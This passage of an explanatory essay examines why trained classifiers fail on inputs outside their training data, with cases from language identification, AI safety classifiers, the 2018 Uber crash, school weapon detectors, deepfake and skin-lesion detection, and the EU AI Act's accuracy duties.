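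Much of the gap comes from the rarity of most languages online. Suppose a language fills one page in 100,000, and the identifier recognises 99% of these pages but also gives the label to 0.1% of all others. Among ten million pages, it finds 99 of the 100 in the language and mislabels about 10,000 others, so only about 1% of the pages with the label are correct. A detector of rare unknown inputs produces mostly false alarms for the same reason. The same identifier would have a precision of 83% on a test with equal amounts of text in 200 languages, where each language makes up 0.5% of the text. Its false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, for half of the labelled web pages to be correct.

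*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect with a tool of the same name that identifies 1,665 languages. *ConLID* (2025) reports that a later version sorts the text in FineWeb-2, a large collection for training language models. On a balanced test, GlotLID labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 91% of its Dzongkha labels were correct. The researchers then repeated the Tibetan sentences 100 times to imitate a much more common language. False Dzongkha labels rose to 10,300 and the share of correct ones fell to 9%, although GlotLID labelled each sentence exactly as before.

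### What ends up under the wrong label

The calculation treats all other pages as equally likely to cause a false label, but in practice the errors cluster. About half of the text that Caswell and colleagues' identifier labeled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English that contained the word "essay" at least three times. Letter sequences such as "essa" are among the most common in Oromo, so the identifier was using a shortcut that had worked on clean test data.

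Most of the text that the language identifier labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had labels for both languages but had been trained on them only in Cyrillic. Although the script was completely different, this is an appearance shift because the correct labels were available.

A language with its own script is not always easy to identify. Of the sentences collected for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, 98.8% were correct. For Cherokee the figure was 16%, because people decorate English text with Cherokee letters that look like Latin ones. Requiring at least 20% of a sentence's words to appear in a Cherokee word list raised the figure to 95%. Across the 17 languages, this filter raised the median from 5.5% to 52.5%. A larger network, trained partly on the noisy web text, raised the median to 71.2% but reached only 47% for Cherokee, since it often misclassified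 English words in Cherokee letters as Cherokee. Neither method worked well for Swiss German, which stayed at 2% with word lists and rose to 16% with the larger network.

Classifiers also mislabel text in languages outside their label set, and the usual tests leave such text out. Kargaran and colleagues measured the effect on CLD3, a Google language identifier with about 100 labels, using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the test contained only languages CLD3 supports, and its answers were limited to those languages, its F1 was 92.2%. When the test included all the translations and CLD3 could use its full list of labels, its average F1 for the same languages fell to 54.4%. Rejecting answers with less than 70% confidence raised it only to 61.8%. GlotLID has a longer list, so fewer of the texts lacked a correct label. Its F1 fell less, from 95.2% to 86.8%, and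 recovered to 90.3% with a 50% confidence cut-off.

GlotLID's Cherokee training data contained nothing in the Cherokee script, and the model labelled 81 Cherokee sentences as Mandarin. Its probabilities for such sentences were spread almost evenly over languages in several other scripts, so a confidence cut-off could probably have rejected many of them. Networks trained to recognise digits are usually much more confident when shown letters, so a cut-off tuned for one kind of classifier may work poorly for another.

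### Adding labels and testing on real web text

The developers of another identifier, OpenLID, tried to reduce these errors by changing the label set. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that in the previous version, which had about 200 languages, Ligurian, a small language of north-western Italy, was a "trash bin" for unrelated text and material that wasn't language. This happened despite a rule that rejected answers with less than 50% confidence. About half of the text collected as Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script, because the identifier's Serbian training data was all in Cyrillic.

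The new version adds training text for Serbian in Latin script and a label for "not a language". On speeches from parliaments, it identified 54% of the Latin-script Serbian, and 95% of the sentences it labelled as Serbian were Serbian. On Twitter, where each test item combined many messages by one person, it recognised only 31% of the Serbian writers. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar that some sentences are correct in all three, and no training data can make a single label right for those sentences. The "not a language" label also caused new errors, because the classifier often applied it to rambling or ungrammatical speech in a known language.

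Tests on real web text suggest that the problem is widespread. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited speakers to label 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages. For the languages it covers, the language identifier GlotLID had an average F1 of 96.5% on professionally translated sentences but 68.6% on the web lines. The two tests cover different languages, so the difference in text type doesn't explain the whole drop. But the researchers used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find these pages, so text that none of the tools recognises is missing. A random sample of the web might well be harder.

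Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, on a sample of their web lines and five other test sets. Its F1 on 76 widely supported languages was 91.8%, close to GlotLID's 93.5%. On 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3% and GlotLID scored 90.0%. The wider comparison favours GlotLID, because much of the test text for rare languages comes from the Bible, which is also GlotLID's main training source for them. GPT-5's weaker results probably come from a lack of training text in these languages, not from a short label set, since a language model can write the name of any language. Newer models trained on more of this text may do better.

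*Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that CommonLingua, a very small, specialised language identifier that covers 61 African languages, outperforms several larger ones on the CommonLID test.

### Safety classifiers on new topics and languages

Companies use safety classifiers to decide whether a message to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. These classifiers usually have two labels, safe and unsafe, so a new kind of harm still has a correct label, unlike a Greek letter shown to a digit classifier. However, a classifier that learned "unsafe" from some topics may not apply it correctly to others. The meaning of "unsafe" can also change, for example when a company forbids something it used to allow, which is a concept shift.

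*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests a classifier on four kinds of harm left out of its training data, measuring how often it labels prompts about them as unsafe. For three of the four, the results were close to those of a classifier trained on all topics, but accuracy fell to 62.2% for copyright violations.

The paper calls 62.2% reasonable for an unseen topic, but the classifier still missed almost four in ten of these prompts. Copyright may be harder because a request to copy a book has little in common with a request for help with violence, so features learned from other harms don't help much. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that labelled every prompt unsafe would score 100%. A full assessment would need harmless prompts on the same topics, such as questions about how copyright works.

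To cover new languages, developers often rely on a pre-trained multilingual model to transfer what a classifier learns in its training languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier intended for 100 languages but trained on safety examples in only 13. The researchers grouped the languages by similarity, chose one or two with plenty of data from each group, and translated their training examples into those. They built the classifier on XLM-R, a model already trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. XLM-R had therefore probably seen ordinary text in the other 87 languages, though the classifier had no safety examples in them. This is an easier case than Amharic was for multilingual BERT.

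*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how its developers check for failures in other languages during training. They test the classifier on an outside collection of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, and treat the gap between these results and its English results as the main warning sign. They track missed harms and false alarms separately, because a change in training can reduce one in English while increasing the other elsewhere. However, both this collection and the classifier's own multilingual training data were translated from English. A good result would show that the classifier recognises the same harms in another language, but not that it recognises insults or threats that English speakers don't use.

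Harmful messages are usually rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags here too. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of harmless ones, only about 8% of its flags are correct. If its false positive rate in another language is 3%, only about 3% of its flags in that language are correct, and it flags three times as many harmless messages from people who write in it. An average over languages could easily hide this if most of the test messages were in English.

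Some harmful requests also differ from the training data in form. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the best of several safety classifiers flagged only 27% of harmful tasks written for AI agents that operate a computer. The researchers suspect that training data limits performance more than model size does.

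## When a trained classifier can be relied on

Designers who deploy a classifier, whether to read digits or screen messages, usually give the same argument for why users can rely on its answers. They reason that the classifier makes about as few mistakes as people on a standard test, that the inputs it will receive resemble the test inputs, that its labels cover those inputs, and that the system will give a warning if an unfamiliar input does arrive.

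If the inputs resemble the test data and the label set covers them, the test score is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. If either condition fails, users depend on a warning that it has failed. That warning must also reach a person or program that responds correctly and in time, a requirement missing from the usual argument.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What an ordinary test score contributes |
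|---|---|---|
| The classifier matches people on the test | Results for people and the classifier on the same inputs | Half of the evidence; someone must also measure the human error rate |
| Inputs in use resemble the test | A labelled sample from the place of use | Nothing |
| The label set covers the inputs | A count of inputs in use that fit no label | Nothing, because every test input has a label |
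| The system warns about unfamiliar inputs | A test with unfamiliar inputs, including some that resemble known ones | Nothing |
| Someone acts on the warning in time | A trial of the whole procedure, including the people | Nothing |

Unfamiliar inputs limit accuracy however good the test score is, and the limit also depends on what people do with the warnings. Let $e$ be the error rate on familiar inputs and $s$ the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Let $r$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system flags, and $q$ the chance that someone handles a flag properly. The share of inputs on which a wrong label takes effect is then at most

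$$(1-s)\,e + s\,(1-rq).$$

With $e$ = 0.2%, $s$ = 5% and $r$ = 80%, the limit is 1.2% if people handle every flag properly and 3.2% if they handle only half of them properly. These are upper limits because the classifier will label some unfamiliar inputs correctly.

### A pedestrian labelled as a vehicle and a bicycle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the system gave her as the car approached at about 44 mph.

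| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
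| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The label set included "pedestrian", but according to the NTSB, the system never applied that label to the woman because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The premise of resemblance therefore failed, because the system met a situation its designers had not prepared it for. The labels alone don't show whether the training data lacked people pushing bicycles. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips are weak evidence about situations that rarely occur there.

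The system had a label for unknown objects, "other", and used it 5.2 seconds before impact. But the software that planned the car's path treated objects with this label as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the way. Each change of label also made the system disregard the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. A label that keeps changing is a sign of an unfamiliar input, but this design made the system less cautious when the label changed.

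The car could probably have stopped in time even without the right label, if it had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle and had braked at once. It was still about 50 metres away at that moment, judging by the speeds in the report, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph under the system's own limits on braking.

Other causes of the crash mattered at least as much as the labels. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. She had looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, and an attentive operator could likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The agency also blames Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight.

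The design left the operator as almost the only safeguard. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, without alerting the operator. It then sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

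### School weapon detectors

Weapon detectors for schools search security camera video for objects that look like guns. On October 20, 2025, a detector made by Omnilert raised an alert about a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the students' complaint, police handcuffed and searched him and three friends, and several officers drew their guns.

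A detector with the labels "gun" and "not a gun" has a correct label for every object, so coverage did not fail. But "not a gun" includes nearly everything that people carry, in every position and light, and no training set can sample all of that well. According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movement, including the position and angle of his hand, had set off the alert. A company spokesperson also mentioned the lighting on the bag. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), but no court has established this.

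At Kenwood, human reviewers corrected the classifier's mistake within two minutes, but the police still came because the principal had not noticed the correction. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

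The lawsuit also claims that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. As Matthews explains, the inspector general's finding was narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that it passed on required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, that would mean about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the other alerts were about replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the share without a police call isn't an error rate. The figures also don't cover guns that the software missed.

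Human review failed in a different way in Florida. On December 9, 2025, a ZeroEyes detector flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown. A police report obtained by News 6 describes the boy holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). He was also wearing camouflage. The reviewers made the same mistake as the software, probably because the images misled both.

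A detector can also fail without making any classification error. In January 2025 a student shot two others at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one. Omnilert's detector was monitoring cameras at the school, but the gun was not visible to them. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes the criminologist Beidi Dong, who says the algorithms are good from a scientific standpoint but nobody yet knows how well they work in real settings. A school needs to know how often a gun will be visible to a camera, as well as how well the detector recognizes guns in clear pictures.

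### Images from new generators

Detectors of AI-generated media usually have two labels, "real" and "fake". The "fake" label covers images from new generators, but these images may lack the traces that identified older fakes. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee found that detectors trained on images from an older kind of generator failed on newer kinds. The detectors had learned to look for particular signs of fakery and labelled everything without those signs "real".

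The newer the generator, the more likely a detector of this kind is to call its images authentic, whereas a digit reader shown a letter outputs an arbitrary digit. Ojha and colleagues then compared images using the features of CLIP, the general model of images and captions, which had not been trained to detect fakes. This raised accuracy on several unseen types of generator by about 26 points, so part of the failure came from features that were too specialised.

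Tests on media in circulation suggest that new generators are not the only reason detectors fail. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that people encountered online in 2024. The AUROC of openly available detectors was 45% to 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks, depending on whether they examined images, sound or video. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The material came from many websites and was in dozens of languages, so compression, editing and unfamiliar speech may explain some of the drop.

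### Skin conditions outside the label set

The clearest failure of coverage comes from a 2019 competition to diagnose skin lesions from close-up photographs. The training images showed eight conditions, and the test images included others. Combalia and colleagues (2022) report in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* that the algorithms did better than expert dermatologists on most of the known conditions. But on conditions absent from training, the experts were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%.

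The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the images of conditions they had not been trained on as malignant. In a clinic, that could lead to many unnecessary biopsies. They labelled most of the rest as harmless conditions, which is safe only if the true condition is also harmless. The experts scored only 26%, so these lesions were difficult for people too.

Changes in appearance contributed too. The best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the conditions, was 82.0% on images from an earlier benchmark but 58.8% on a collection meant to be closer to clinical practice. Hair, pen marks and the hospital that took the picture affected the results. The algorithms date from 2019, and newer ones may do better on the known conditions.

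### Where closed-set classifiers work well

These cases involve streets, schools, the internet and hospitals, where nobody controls what appears in front of the camera. Many classifiers work under much easier conditions. Suppose an insurer prints 12 types of form, puts a code on each, and scans them all on one model of scanner. The insurer knows the complete label set because it designed the forms, and it controls their appearance, so next month's scans will resemble the test scans. An error rate measured on a few thousand forms is then good evidence of future accuracy, and the insurer would gain little from a classifier that could also recognise other kinds of document.

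Designers can also add checks that don't depend on the classifier's confidence. For example, bank card numbers end in a check digit, which a simple formula computes from the other digits. If a digit reader gets one digit wrong, the check fails. If it gets several wrong, the number still passes about one time in ten. Such a check is a better warning than softmax because it uses information from outside the image.

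A classifier is also easier to rely on when its errors do little harm. If it misreads a postcode, the letter goes to the wrong town, where someone can redirect it. An operator can reasonably accept occasional errors like this to save a great deal of labour, even without a reliable way to detect unfamiliar input.

A classifier can therefore be reliable enough to use even though it might some day meet an unknown input. That depends on how often such inputs arrive and how much harm a wrong label does. But the conditions that make it reliable depend on the workplace, so they can disappear while the classifier stays the same. The insurer may buy a new scanner, redesign a form or start accepting photographs from customers' phones, and it has never controlled the handwriting on the forms.

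### Testing on categories and scripts held out of training

An office that can't control its inputs can at least test a classifier on unfamiliar ones before relying on it. Larson, Lim and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022) for classifiers that sort documents into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and CVs. The standard collection for this task, RVL-CDIP, consists of scanned papers from lawsuits against tobacco companies, none later than 2006.

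The researchers gathered two new test sets: 1,002 documents that belonged to the known categories but came from other sources, many of them recent, and 3,415 documents that fitted no category, such as sheet music and timelines. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for distinguishing the second set by softmax confidence, first from the old test documents and then from the first new set.

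| Network | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new documents | AUROC against old test | AUROC against new documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 72.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 88.1% | 64.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 84.9% | 58.1% |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 84.2% | 62.0% |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 87.1% | 62.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 83.8% | 59.2% |

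The networks seemed fairly good at detecting documents from unknown categories when the documents from known categories came from the tobacco papers, but detection got much worse when those also came from new sources. Confidence had partly reflected whether a document looked like the tobacco papers, whatever its category. Using the energy score instead of softmax hardly helped, and the AUROC for DiT, the best network, still fell from 88.8% to 75.3%. A test of rejection should therefore include known categories with a new appearance as well as unknown categories.

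Larson and colleagues also tested whether accuracy dropped because the training documents had marks from old scanners, while most of the new documents were clean digital files. Adding similar marks to the new documents lowered DiT's accuracy further, to 70.6%, and made little difference to the other networks. A different mix of categories isn't the main cause either, since DiT scored 80.5% when each category counted equally. These networks are old, and newer ones may handle modern documents better.

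The same kind of test works for scripts. A designer with ten scripts can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each has had its turn. But the number of scripts then limits the conclusion, however many images each contains. Suppose a rejection rule works on all $n$ held-out scripts, and that these are a random sample of the scripts that will arrive. The 95% upper limit on the share of scripts where the rule fails is

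$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The limit is 26% for ten scripts, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Designers choose scripts they can find data for, and these are probably easier than the rest.

A held-out category must also be new to the whole system. A network pre-trained on web data may have seen thousands of Greek letters before the designer removed Greek from the final training set. The test result would still apply to Greek, but it would be a poor guide to performance on a script that is rare online.

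### Stating what a classifier covers

Held-out tests are of little use to a buyer who never learns the results. A coverage statement lists the labels, the sources of the training data, the test conditions and the known failures. For Prabhu's Kannada network, it might include separate accuracy figures for the writers in Bangalore and the volunteers in California, and a warning that the network labels every input as a Kannada digit.

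A short list of supported categories can be misleading even if it is accurate. For example, the earlier version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian but had learned it only in Cyrillic. Developers should therefore list each combination of language and script they tested. For a weapon detector, they should list the distances, lighting and camera positions at which it works. A student wounded in the Nashville shooting is suing Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. According to Matthews, the lawsuit alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose such limits.

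Sellers have a reason to overstate what their classifiers cover. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Evolv, whose entry scanners had failed to stop a student from bringing a hunting knife into a school in Utica, New York. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about its products and let schools cancel their contracts, according to Undark. Even an honest statement of coverage helps only if the user notices when an input falls outside that coverage. For example, a notice that a digit reader covers only Western digits is little help to a clerk who can't tell them from Bengali ones.

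### Human review, monitoring and retraining

Sending rejected inputs to a person helps most when that person has information that the classifier lacked. A clerk who sees the whole page can recognise a Bengali 4, for example. The reviewers of the clarinet alert might have done better with a longer recording or a call to the school. Reviewers become less attentive when nearly every flag is a false alarm, as happens when unknown inputs are rare. The NTSB calls a similar decline in people who supervise automation "automation complacency". Reviewing rejected inputs also can't catch unfamiliar inputs that the classifier accepts with high confidence.

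To find errors among accepted answers, someone has to check a random sample of them. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But if a new script appears on one form in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding an example. Automatic monitoring of average confidence or features takes less work and can reveal a new scanner within hours, but it can miss a concept shift or raise an alarm over a harmless change in paper colour. With either method, the operator finds out only after the classifier has processed some of the new inputs.

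Retraining can add the missing examples or labels. Adding labels can make a classifier less accurate on the old ones. Cireşan and colleagues' network, for example, made more errors on digits after it also had to recognise letters. Training on the classifier's own accepted answers can also reinforce its errors. If a digit reader has labelled 500 Greek letters as 8s and these go back into the training set, the next version will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

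A successful retest on the case that led to a repair is weak evidence that the repair works in other cases. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That may well be true, but the engineers knew which situation the software had to handle. To show that the repair works more generally, they would need to test it on situations they hadn't used in making it, such as a person pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

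### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, employment and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

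For robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings or from their interaction with people and other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are possible means. Systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later training. Feeding the 500 mislabelled letters back to the digit reader would create this risk.

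These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect shortly before that date and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

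Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explicitly require tests on categories or scripts held out of training. A provider could correctly declare an accuracy of 99.8% from an ordinary closed-set test. Article 13 partly closes this gap by requiring the instructions to also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. In a multilingual country, it is foreseeable that a digit reader will be given a form in another script, so a provider there would find it hard to defend instructions that didn't mention this.
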